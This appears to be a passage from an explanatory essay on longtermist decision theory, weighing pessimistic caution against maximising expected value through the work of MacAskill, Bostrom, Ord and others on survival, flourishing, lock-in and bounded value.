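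The proofs assume that the agent's models of the world include the true one, that its models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy, and that its rewards never fall below some small positive number. Nobody could run the ideal agent in practice because the calculations are too large. The result about new events also has a drawback, because an agent that never does anything unprecedented will never cause a good thing for the first time. Many of the improvements people most admire, such as the abolition of slavery, were once unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

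*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) is about a machine that has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. The machine can consider far more plans than it has data about. Most plans are bad, so if it trusts its estimates, it will probably choose a bad plan that looks good by chance, as we would expect from the optimiser's curse. A civilisation is in much the same position when it has one history to learn from and can't test whole futures.

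A machine can underestimate most of the good plans without harm as long as it identifies one of them, but overestimating a single terrible plan can be ruinous because the machine will choose it. Buckman and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each plan's estimated value in proportion to how uncertain that estimate is. They prove that this method has better worst-case guarantees, and their experiments with a simple grid world and four small video games support the theory. But they conclude that the best amount of pessimism generally lies between none and the maximum. With the full penalty, a machine may reject a better new plan because it has too little data about it.

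### A badly placed floor

These results support caution about uncertain options, but someone still has to decide how much caution is enough. Ben-Haim recommends asking how wrong an estimate could be before the option fell below the least acceptable outcome, or floor, and choosing the option with the most room for error. In a simple case, the room for error is the estimated value minus the floor, divided by the size of a typical error. The typical errors are again 20 for strategy A and 5 for strategy B. With a floor of 10, A has room for 1.15 typical errors and B for 2, so B is safer. With a floor of 18, A has room for 0.75 and B for only 0.4, so A is safer. The ranking changes at a floor of about 15.7, and whether the floor should be above or below that can't be worked out from the estimates.

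People can also set a minimum for the wrong thing. The government in the earlier example might stop trying to maximise comfort and just require at least 80 units of it. If it met this modest standard while keeping 20 units of freedom, it would have doubled the value of its society. But it could also meet the standard by spending 80 units on comfort, leaving the other 20 unused, and closing the courts and newspapers. The true value of the society would then be zero, even though the government would have avoided disaster by its own measure.

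## The case for aiming at a great future

A civilisation can set a sensible minimum standard, stay above it for millions of years, and still achieve only a small part of the value it could have achieved. MacAskill expects roughly this to happen if humanity avoids catastrophe. In the *Better Futures* essays, he argues that improving the future we get if we survive is about as important as making sure we survive.

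### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill splits the value of the long-term future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a percentage of the value of a "best feasible future". A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. The expected value of the future is S × F.

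Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, figures that MacAskill calls close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

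Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Phil Trammell, repeats the comparison for other estimates.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

The ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which is greater than one whenever S is greater than F. So the argument holds even if survival is unlikely, as long as humanity is further from the maximum for flourishing than from the maximum for survival. In a comment on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a reader who works on controlling advanced artificial intelligence objected that nobody who studies the problem closely can put the chance of disaster below 10%. But even if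 humanity had only a 30% chance of surviving, flourishing would have almost four times as much room for improvement, as long as F stayed at 10%. If the chance were 5%, survival would have more room for improvement. The argument depends more on the low figure for F, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend in *No Easy Eutopia* by arguing that a great future is a narrow target.

A depessimiser is more likely to object to the scale. MacAskill defines value so that moving from a future worth 50% of the best to one worth 60% is exactly as important as moving from 0% to 10%. Someone with a floor at 10% would care only about the second move. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026, Moorhouse gave a related warning that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one sounds barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and could dwarf everything humanity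 has achieved so far.

The two factors, survival and flourishing, don't separate the depessimiser's concerns from the optimiser's, because a future of endless misery usually counts as survival. In the three-strategy example, the bold strategy A has a 75% chance of avoiding an empty future, and its non-empty futures are worth 44 on average. The careful strategy B has a 92% chance, but its non-empty futures are worth about 22. A has the higher expected value, 33 to 20, because of its greater flourishing. Yet replacing A's terrible futures with acceptable ones would raise its flourishing from 44 to 52 without changing the chance of a great future. MacAskill accepts that preventing s-risks is work on flourishing and might even be the top priority. His draft estimate is that suffering deserves four to ten times the weight of happiness. He still suspects that creating more good matters more, because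 he expects missed opportunities to be more common than horrors and finds s-risks hard to reduce. But A does worse than the ultra-cautious strategy C if the terrible future is more than 5.2 times as bad as the great one is good, and that threshold is within his range.

MacAskill and Trammell add that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably not a very good one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and flourishing is 10%. But if an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so the expected flourishing of the future it saves is only 1.9%. Preventing catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of the value calculated from the averages.

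One reader replied that competition between companies and countries may make the world both more dangerous and more creative, so a saved world might be better than average. MacAskill granted that competition has often worked well, but doubted that we can infer much from this about a world with far more advanced technology.

### Neglected, but perhaps hard to change

How much good one more person can do by working on a problem depends on its size, how many people already work on it, and how easy it is to make progress on it.

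MacAskill expects survival to attract far more effort than flourishing, since hardly anybody wants to die. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people would pay much to stop their descendants making a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out.

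Forethought puts the difference in scale at about 100 times. If the other two considerations cancel out, flourishing should be about 100 times the priority, yet Forethought claims only that it is at least "in the same ballpark". This modest conclusion makes sense if Forethought doubts its own tractability estimate, which it calls the least certain of the three. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic on its own, but deciding who may own other star systems, or what rights digital minds should have, would take laws and probably treaties, which would leave some people worse off. Much of the work also concerns technologies that don't exist yet.

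Their best evidence to the contrary is that work on engineered plagues and hostile artificial intelligence looked just as hopeless a decade earlier, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Research and new organisations then made it practical. They suggest starting with small versions of the large problems. Rules for mining asteroids, for example, could set precedents for dividing up the stars. This history is a good reason to investigate, though the growth of a field doesn't show that the problem it works on has shrunk.

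Michael Dickens had earlier made a more cautious case for concern about "disappointing futures", in which civilisation lasts and avoids dystopia but never comes close to its potential. It might never leave the solar system, or might spread the suffering of wild animals to other planets. Dickens gathered the few long-range forecasts of catastrophe. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of avoiding extinction over five centuries at perhaps 70%, Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, and Ord gave humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. Hardly any forecasts existed for disappointing futures, so Dickens polled a Facebook group for effective altruists. The 12 respondents gave humanity, on average, a 19% chance of achieving its potential and a 39% chance of a disappointing future, which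 leaves 42% for existential catastrophe.

Twelve answers can't establish how likely anything is, and on every question these ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more. But Dickens's argument doesn't depend on a precise probability. If a disappointing future has at least a 5% chance, and falls nearly as far short of the best future as extinction does, the two dangers are within about a factor of ten of each other in importance.

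Dickens also gives an example in which the difference is vast. Extinction, staying on Earth and filling the galaxy each have a one-in-three chance, and filling the galaxy is a trillion times as valuable as staying on Earth. Turning every Earth-bound future into a galactic one is then a trillion times better than turning every extinction into an Earth-bound future. But this result depends on assuming that humanity always stays on Earth if it is saved from extinction. If it went on to fill the galaxy in half of those cases, preventing extinction would be worth about half as much as turning every Earth-bound future into a galactic one.

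Dickens still thought that preventing catastrophes was probably the better use of extra effort. If people in the far future want a great outcome and can't bring it about, it is hard to see why people today would succeed. One possible answer is that civilisation becomes harder to steer as it grows.

### Why early choices might last

Many longtermists think extinction is special because it is permanent, while the effects of other choices fade over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill begins by questioning how special extinction is. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 75% chance that another civilisation would replace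 ours. If the replacements were as good as we are on average, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than it seems. Anyone who thinks they would be worse is already predicting how present choices affect the quality of civilisation in the distant future.

To answer the objection fully, MacAskill needs to identify effects that could have gone another way, last for much of civilisation's life, and predictably make it better or worse. History offers few clear examples. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly and then settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and faced events they hadn't foreseen. He thinks advanced artificial intelligence could remove all these limits within years or decades.

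A dominant government could, for instance, build an artificial intelligence whose only goal was to enforce a constitution, and give it command of the police and army. The government could store copies in many places and periodically wake the original to check that the working copies hadn't drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Rulers could also stay alive indefinitely or copy themselves. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, every soldier and official could have been a copy of him. Rulers could also design citizens who sincerely approved of them, and then they wouldn't need secret police. People could even edit their own minds. A zealot, for example, could choose never to doubt again.

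Other changes would make such plans less likely to be disrupted. Once people had discovered nearly everything, no new invention could overturn the existing order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, the balance of power might stop changing if star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer, because whoever arrived first could keep them forever.

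Lock-in can happen in stages. A government that can secure its power for ten years may use them to secure another 20, and those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He estimates that uncertainty about the value of the future, measured by its variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or a takeover by artificial intelligence.

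A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill's summary of the argument, thought that redesigning minds would make society less stable. It could, since people who can edit their values can change them faster. But a few powerful people could still make the effects last by using the technology to stay the same and to stop others from replacing them. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could lock in, but think that concern for the distant future is unlikely to be among them, because people favour themselves and those close to them and aren't moved much by an abstract ideal about strangers yet unborn. If they are right, the same mechanisms are more likely to preserve selfish or cruel values than the ones MacAskill hopes for.

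Both sides can use the case for lasting influence. Most of its vivid examples involve dictators and zealots, and a depessimiser can accept all of them as reasons to prevent permanent tyranny. Those who argue for aiming higher must also show that people can make good outcomes last without making their mistakes last too.

### Existential hope

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) introduces terms for lasting changes for the better. It defines an existential catastrophe by the expected value lost, an approach that Greaves later considered. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a permanent tyranny is worth 0, and the chance of escaping a tyranny is 5%. A tyrant's victory then lowers the expected value from 100 to 5, so it counts as a catastrophe even if people later escape.

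The escape would then raise the expected value from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been one. They call the chance of such an event existential hope. Greaves also treats existential eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of existential catastrophe.

The standard is meant to be high. Skoglund (2023) reports in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* that Cotton-Barratt doubted that machines doing all the work needed to keep everyone comfortable would qualify, because the effect on the long-term future is unclear. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes existential hope, applies the word more broadly, to inventions such as safe fusion power.

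An optimiser weighs gains and losses alike, so looking for catastrophes while ignoring their opposites would be arbitrary. A depessimiser can reject this symmetry and still value the escape from tyranny, because it moves humanity away from a terrible outcome. The two would disagree about an event that made an already decent future great. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of people pursuing existential hope is those who try to prepare the world well for whatever obstacles come, and in practice a depessimiser would gladly join them.

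### Three objections from the depessimiser

People disagree about what a great future would be. Moorhouse describes a division between those who want the future to stay recognisably human and those who hope that very different minds, with different values, will replace us. The two groups could cooperate to prevent a catastrophe and still disagree about what should follow. MacAskill replies that nobody should choose a destination yet, because we have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like.

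*No Easy Eutopia* compares a near-best future to an island that an expedition hopes to reach. A reader in the discussion thread accepted that the island is small, but noted that the essays are pessimistic about reaching it. The reader asked why the crew shouldn't concentrate on improving the ship and moving to better waters, which would leave them better off even if they never found the island. An optimiser could answer that a small chance of reaching the island might be worth more than any improvement along the way, but a depessimiser distrusts that kind of gamble.

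The pursuit of utopia has also caused terrible harm, which led Popper to prefer piecemeal reform. MacAskill concedes that thinking about better futures can seem "creepily Utopian" and that some twentieth-century utopian movements were extraordinarily harmful. Skoglund adds that enthusiasm for very positive futures may make people overconfident or speed up the development of dangerous technology.

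MacAskill's remarks about autocracy show how an optimiser could be drawn towards such risks. He observes that if value grows in proportion to resources, a real chance of a near-best outcome can be better than a guaranteed decent one. The natural objection to an autocrat, that the wrong person might take charge, is therefore weak when applied to autocracy beyond the solar system. He does not endorse autocracy, and says he feels torn and has a strong presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised institutions. A depessimiser would have reason to reject the gamble even without that presumption.

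The last objection, raised by several readers, is that a great future needs survival first, and getting through one century isn't enough without existential security. MacAskill replied that later risk reduces the value of work on survival and work on flourishing equally. If L is the chance of surviving all later centuries, the value of the future becomes S × L × F, so a low L shrinks the gains from raising S and F in the same proportion. This is correct as long as neither kind of work changes L. MacAskill thinks that measures that do change L, such as making human decisions wiser, tend to resemble work on flourishing.

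Readers could also argue from Bostrom's point about delay that a secure civilisation can improve the future later with little loss, but this holds only if the future stays open in the meantime. If the events that end the danger also settle who holds power and what they value, people who wait until they are safe may be too late to improve the future.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's answer to these objections is to aim at an intermediate state instead of a final one. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Aiming for one is like climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness and unsure where to go, or getting a good education as a teenager with no career in mind. The long reflection that Ord proposed is one form a viatopia might take.

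MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which every generation has got wrong, and with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for steady improvement without a final goal. Solving the most urgent problems one by one has many merits, but MacAskill thinks it gives too little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together. People can't use it to decide whether to speed up artificial intelligence to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and coordination.

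He describes what a viatopia would contain using Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things people want whatever their other goals. A society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional.

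A depessimiser could support almost everything on this list. A civilisation that was safe from catastrophe, free from tyranny and able to correct its mistakes would meet most reasonable minimum standards. The list contains a tension, since MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn. He has called this the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu object that a society which locks in tolerance also gives intolerant movements room to grow, and one of them might win. People who fear s-risks have a similar reason to ask which futures a viatopia would keep possible, because an open future can include terrible outcomes as well as good ones.

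The remaining disagreement is about a society that is safe and contented but not on track for a near-best future. Such a society isn't a viatopia, though many depessimisers would be happy to stop there. Suppose one strategy guarantees an acceptable future worth 20. Another leads through a viatopia, with a 50% chance of a great future worth 100, a 49% chance of an acceptable one and a 1% chance of a terrible one worth −100. The second strategy has an expected value of 58.8, almost three times that of the first, so an optimiser would choose it. A depessimiser who wants the best chance of a future that is at least acceptable would choose the first, because the second carries a 1% risk of a terrible one.

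## How value is spread across possible futures

In the three-strategy example, an optimiser prefers the bold strategy A because a great future is worth five times as much as an acceptable one. If a great future were worth 25 instead of 100, the expected values would be 10.5 for A, 16.25 for the careful strategy B and 12 for the ultra-cautious strategy C. The optimiser would then choose B, which is already the choice of a depessimiser who wants the best chance of an acceptable future.

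| Value of a great future | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.5 | 16.25 | 12 | B |
| 48 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 12 | A and B |
| 100 | 33 | 20 | 12 | A |
| 1,000 | 303 | 65 | 12 | A |

The probabilities and the optimiser's attitude to risk are the same in every row. Much of the dispute over the two aims therefore depends on how much better the best futures are than decent ones, and on how many likely futures lie in between.

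### All or nothing

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They think the rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which is that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can bring about a future outside these two clusters.

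Bostrom suggested something similar in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had argued that smaller lasting improvements might matter as much as preventing catastrophes. Bostrom agreed that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. His two reasons to expect such a divide were that extinction is all or nothing and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time.

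If Dichotomy is true, people can improve the future only by moving probability from the worthless cluster to the valuable one, which amounts to preventing existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi grant the two further assumptions this argument needs, that people can noticeably change the probability of catastrophe and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters.

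### The price of a safer world

To compare the two ways of improving the future, MacAskill and Assadi split the overall impact of an action into two parts:

overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

Here x is the action and b is a baseline in which somebody wastes the time or money instead. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Catastrophe has a value of zero, so the overall impact is PₓKₓ − P_bK_b, and adding and subtracting PₓK_b gives the formula. The first part, the existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second, the trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

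In their main example, Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering whether to form a powerful world government. This would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future is worth 1 without the world government, P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the overall impact is −0.04. Under Maxipok, governments should form the world government, but the optimiser should reject it, and would accept it only if the original risk of extinction were above 5%.

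Suppose instead that the 5% loss comes from a 5% chance that the world government becomes a tyranny that destroys all the future's value, and that it otherwise does no harm. The expected value is still 0.95, but the chance of existential catastrophe rises from 1% to 5%, so maxipok rules out the world government too. The same expected loss therefore affects maxipok's ranking when it is concentrated in a few futures, but not when it is spread thinly across all of them.

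The formula also leaves out differences in value between catastrophes, which matter to people who fear terrible futures more than empty ones. Including these differences adds a third part, (1 − Pₓ)(Lₓ − L_b), where L is the average value of the future if a catastrophe happens. Turning strategy A's terrible futures into empty ones adds 5 to the expected value without changing the 70% chance of an acceptable future or better, or the value of those futures. A future of endless torment doesn't belong in a cluster near zero, so anyone who thinks such futures are possible has a reason to doubt Dichotomy.

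### Whether good societies converge

Bostrom's suggestion about the best possible path could make Dichotomy true if any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value went on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. In that case, the harm done by the world government would fade as civilisation improved, and only the reduction in extinction risk would last.

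Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The resulting society could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. A dictator might discover what was morally right and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments to avoid being persuaded. Competition couldn't push the society in any particular direction either, because it would have no rivals.

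A better argument for convergence is that extra wealth adds less and less to a person's own comfort, while someone who wants to do good can always do more with more. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln x + y/1,000,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They will spend their first million units on themselves and the rest on doing good, so they look completely selfish with a million units but give away 99.9999% of a trillion. If future people are rich enough, they could devote nearly all of civilisation's resources to doing good even if they care only faintly about morality.

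MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't fade. People might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. The desire to be the richest person in the world fades once someone satisfies it, but if many people have it, they can compete for wealth without end. People who devote nearly everything to a moral cause may also choose the wrong one and, for example, fill galaxies with temples to their god.

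One reader of the article thought that people who want to do whatever is right, and know they may be mistaken, would come to similar views once they pooled their evidence. People committed to particular causes wouldn't. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no amount of information will make them agree. Even if everyone did agree, they might agree on something mediocre. Dichotomy would still hold if the only two clusters were extinction and a single mediocre society, but there is little reason to expect just one such society.

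### Whether value has an upper limit

Near-best futures might also be common if there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, with peace, scientific progress, a restored natural world and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Hardly anyone would give up this future for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that common-sense utopia has a large share of the value any future could have.

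An upper limit on value would also solve the St Petersburg game, a puzzle about expected value. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value without such a limit should pay any price to play. With the limit, no prize is good enough to justify paying any price.

Bounded total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a limit. For example, let W be total wellbeing measured in common-sense utopias, and the value of the future be W/(W + 1). One utopia achieves 50% of the maximum, nine achieve 90%, and 99 achieve 99%. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems, but settling most of them would add almost no value. Nearly every future with a few flourishing worlds would therefore be almost as good as the best one.

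This supports Dichotomy only if the limit is in a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already, or there would be little left to gain by preventing extinction.

A limit on the value of the whole universe causes other problems. The best thing to do today would depend on how well people lived in ancient societies and on whether distant galaxies contain happy aliens. Suppose the universe already contains as much wellbeing as 10³⁰ common-sense utopias. Under the formula above, the trillionth utopia humans add is worth almost exactly as much as the first, so someone who holds this view should act much as if value had no limit. But this depends on how quickly the curve flattens. With tanh, which MacAskill and Assadi give as an example, the first new utopia would close about 86% of the remaining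 gap to the limit, no matter how good the universe already was.

### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse sort moral views by how easily a future can satisfy them. They use gambles to compare how good futures are, so a great future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the great future and a 50% chance of extinction is better than getting the other for certain. On an "easygoing" view, many likely futures achieve at least half of the best feasible value, while on a "fussy" view hardly any do, perhaps fewer than 1%, unless people try more seriously than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

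Most of the views they consider are fussy. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a flourishing Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. A civilisation that settled all of them would still fall short unless it used most of their resources nearly as well as possible.

An upper limit on value can make a view easygoing if it applies only to the difference humanity makes, ignoring the rest of the universe. Even then, it matters whether goods and bads are combined before or after the limit is applied. Suppose the limit is applied using the formula W/(W + 1), and one future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while another contains 5 units of good and no bad. Subtracting bad from good first leaves 9 units in the first future and 5 in the second, which the formula converts to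 0.90 and 0.83, so the first future ranks higher. Applying the formula to good and bad separately gives 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 for the first future and 0.83 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more natural to treat goods and bads separately, but this makes a view extremely fussy. If one star system among 10²² is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good, it cancels half the value of everything else. An optimiser who holds this view would act much like a depessimiser, because once civilisation contained a reasonable amount of good, most further improvement would come from eliminating the remaining bads.

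Subtracting first avoids this result but leads to another strange one. Suppose happiness elsewhere exactly balances a million galaxies of misery, so the future as a whole is no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would turn it into a mostly great future. This view is the only easygoing one in their survey, and they don't find it very plausible.

Even a common-sense utopia could be far from ideal, because its contented inhabitants could be making a serious moral mistake without noticing. They might own digital minds that deserve rights. Or they might give digital minds the vote and lose control to them, along with whatever is distinctively valuable about humanity. They might fill the world with blissful machines that have no knowledge or friendships. Or, if only experience matters, they might pursue knowledge and friendships with resources that could have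 produced far more bliss. Which of these would be a disaster depends on the moral view, so often no choice is safe on every view. Many religious believers, environmentalists and opponents of abortion already think the world is in the middle of a moral catastrophe, though they disagree about what it is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse model this fragility by treating a future's value as the product of independent factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.82 but a value of 0.1. If each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9% has a value of 0.48.

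The five factors may not be independent, since a society that handles freedom well may also be more likely to handle digital minds well. If all five always had the same score, the expected value would be about 0.17, more than five times as high as under independence. In either case, the model doesn't support Dichotomy, because it produces many futures of low but very different value, with no sharp gap between the failures and the successes.

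### A limit on good but not on bad

Ten hellish solar systems seem about ten times as bad as one, even though ten wonderful ones may not seem ten times as good. MacAskill and Assadi test this intuition by imagining a future in which the whole solar system supports a huge number of long lives full of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can leave that future alone or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or multiply the number of victims by ten. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the decision-maker should use the technology only if the chance of multiplying them is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this threshold fairly plausible, and think that any terrible future could become twice as bad if it were made much larger.

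When value has an upper limit but no lower limit, an optimiser has a strong reason to concentrate on avoiding terrible futures. If a great future is again worth only 25 and a terrible future is worth x, the expected values are 15.5 + 0.05x for A, 18.25 + 0.02x for B and 12 for C. B beats A at every negative x, and C beats B once x is below −312.5. When the great future was worth 100, C became the best choice only below −520, so the optimiser switches to the safest strategy at a milder level of disaster when it has less to gain from success.

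The numbers become far more extreme on the scale of the accessible universe. Common-sense utopia needs only one solar system and, on this view, is already near the upper limit on value. If a civilisation devoted all 10²² accessible star systems to making things as bad as possible, the result would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Human survival would have negative expected value if the chance of such a future were greater than about one in 10²², roughly the chance of getting 73 heads in a row. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that, on this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. That would be the opposite of following maxipok, so the principle can't be defended by assuming an upper limit on value.

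The same conclusion would apply to Strategy C. If it carried even a one-in-10²⁰ chance of a future worth −10²², its expected value would fall from 12 to −88, well below that of extinction.

A reader of the article doubted that the far future would contain vast numbers of unbearable lives, reasoning that beings who could end their lives would do so. The reader made an exception for victims created to threaten compassionate people. This argument is a reason to lower the probability of such a future, but not to one in 10²², because nobody understands the distant future well enough to be that confident.

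Another response is to put a lower limit on badness as well. Many people adopt an upper limit on value to avoid sacrificing everything for a minute chance of paradise, but without a lower limit they face the same problem with a minute chance of hell. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that when a world is already close to the lower limit, it could be right to add any amount of further misery in exchange for a little happiness. Anyone who rejects a lower limit for this reason, but still doesn't want a one-in-10²² chance to decide everything, has to question using expected value for such tiny probabilities.

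The same problem affects some depessimisers. A tail average over the worst 10% of outcomes would include the one-in-10²⁰ future, whose enormous negative value would dominate the result. A depessimiser who maximises the chance of an acceptable future avoids this, but only by treating torment and painless extinction as equal failures.

### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

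Dichotomy might hold without convergence or an upper limit if one way of using matter and energy produced vastly more value than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of that use "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that made anything else would achieve almost nothing compared with one that made valorium. Their precise version requires the best uses of resources to be, on average, more than a thousand times as efficient as other likely uses that do some good.

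How valuable the future is depends on how people are likely to use resources, and they will often be trying to make something good. Almost all possible arrangements of matter have no value, but that doesn't settle how value is spread across possible futures. Very few arrangements of matter are working cars, yet General Motors makes cars because it sets out to.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said something similar about the few seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Some reported much larger ratios, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

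Research on perception suggests the opposite. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern, though this may be true only within one kind of experience. Holding newborn twins might be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

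Another test is to imagine a choice between two decades. In the first, you are certain to have ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. In the second, you have a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible for any being, and otherwise ten years that feel neutral. If you prefer the certain decade, you don't seem to think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have known. But you may be unable to imagine an experience that good. Humans didn't evolve to be happy. A predator can destroy an animal's chance of having offspring within minutes, but nothing can improve that chance as much in the same time. This helps explain why intense pain comes more easily than intense joy. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joys as extreme as our worst pains.

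MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which is compatible with the more confident claims in *No Easy Eutopia*. Those claims require only that few uses of resources are more than half as good as the best. A civilisation that used its resources a fifth as well as possible would fall far short of a great future but still be far from worthless.

### Divided space and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that make valorium hold 30% of the accessible star systems, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. It could just as easily achieve 10% or 60%. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival. Raising the valorium makers' share from 30% to 31% would increase the future's expected value by 0.9% of the maximum, while raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% would increase it by 0.3%. MacAskill and Assadi add that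 individuals may divide their own resources, spending some on themselves, some on real moral goods and some on mistaken causes.

A reader replied that if space is divided among enough groups, their differences will average out. Suppose 10,000 territories of equal size each have an independent 30% chance of making valorium. Nearly every surviving future would then have a share between 29% and 31%. There would be two clusters again, one at extinction and one near 30%, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before settlement began. This is a good reply if the groups develop independently. But a treaty about who may settle space, or a moral movement that spread before anyone left, could influence thousands of territories at once and move the whole cluster.

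MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody should be confident about how value is spread across possible futures. Suppose you give a 50% chance to Dichotomy, on which futures are worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance to a view on which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Your overall chance of a future worth between 10 and 90 is then 40%, which is too high for your combined estimate to fit Dichotomy.

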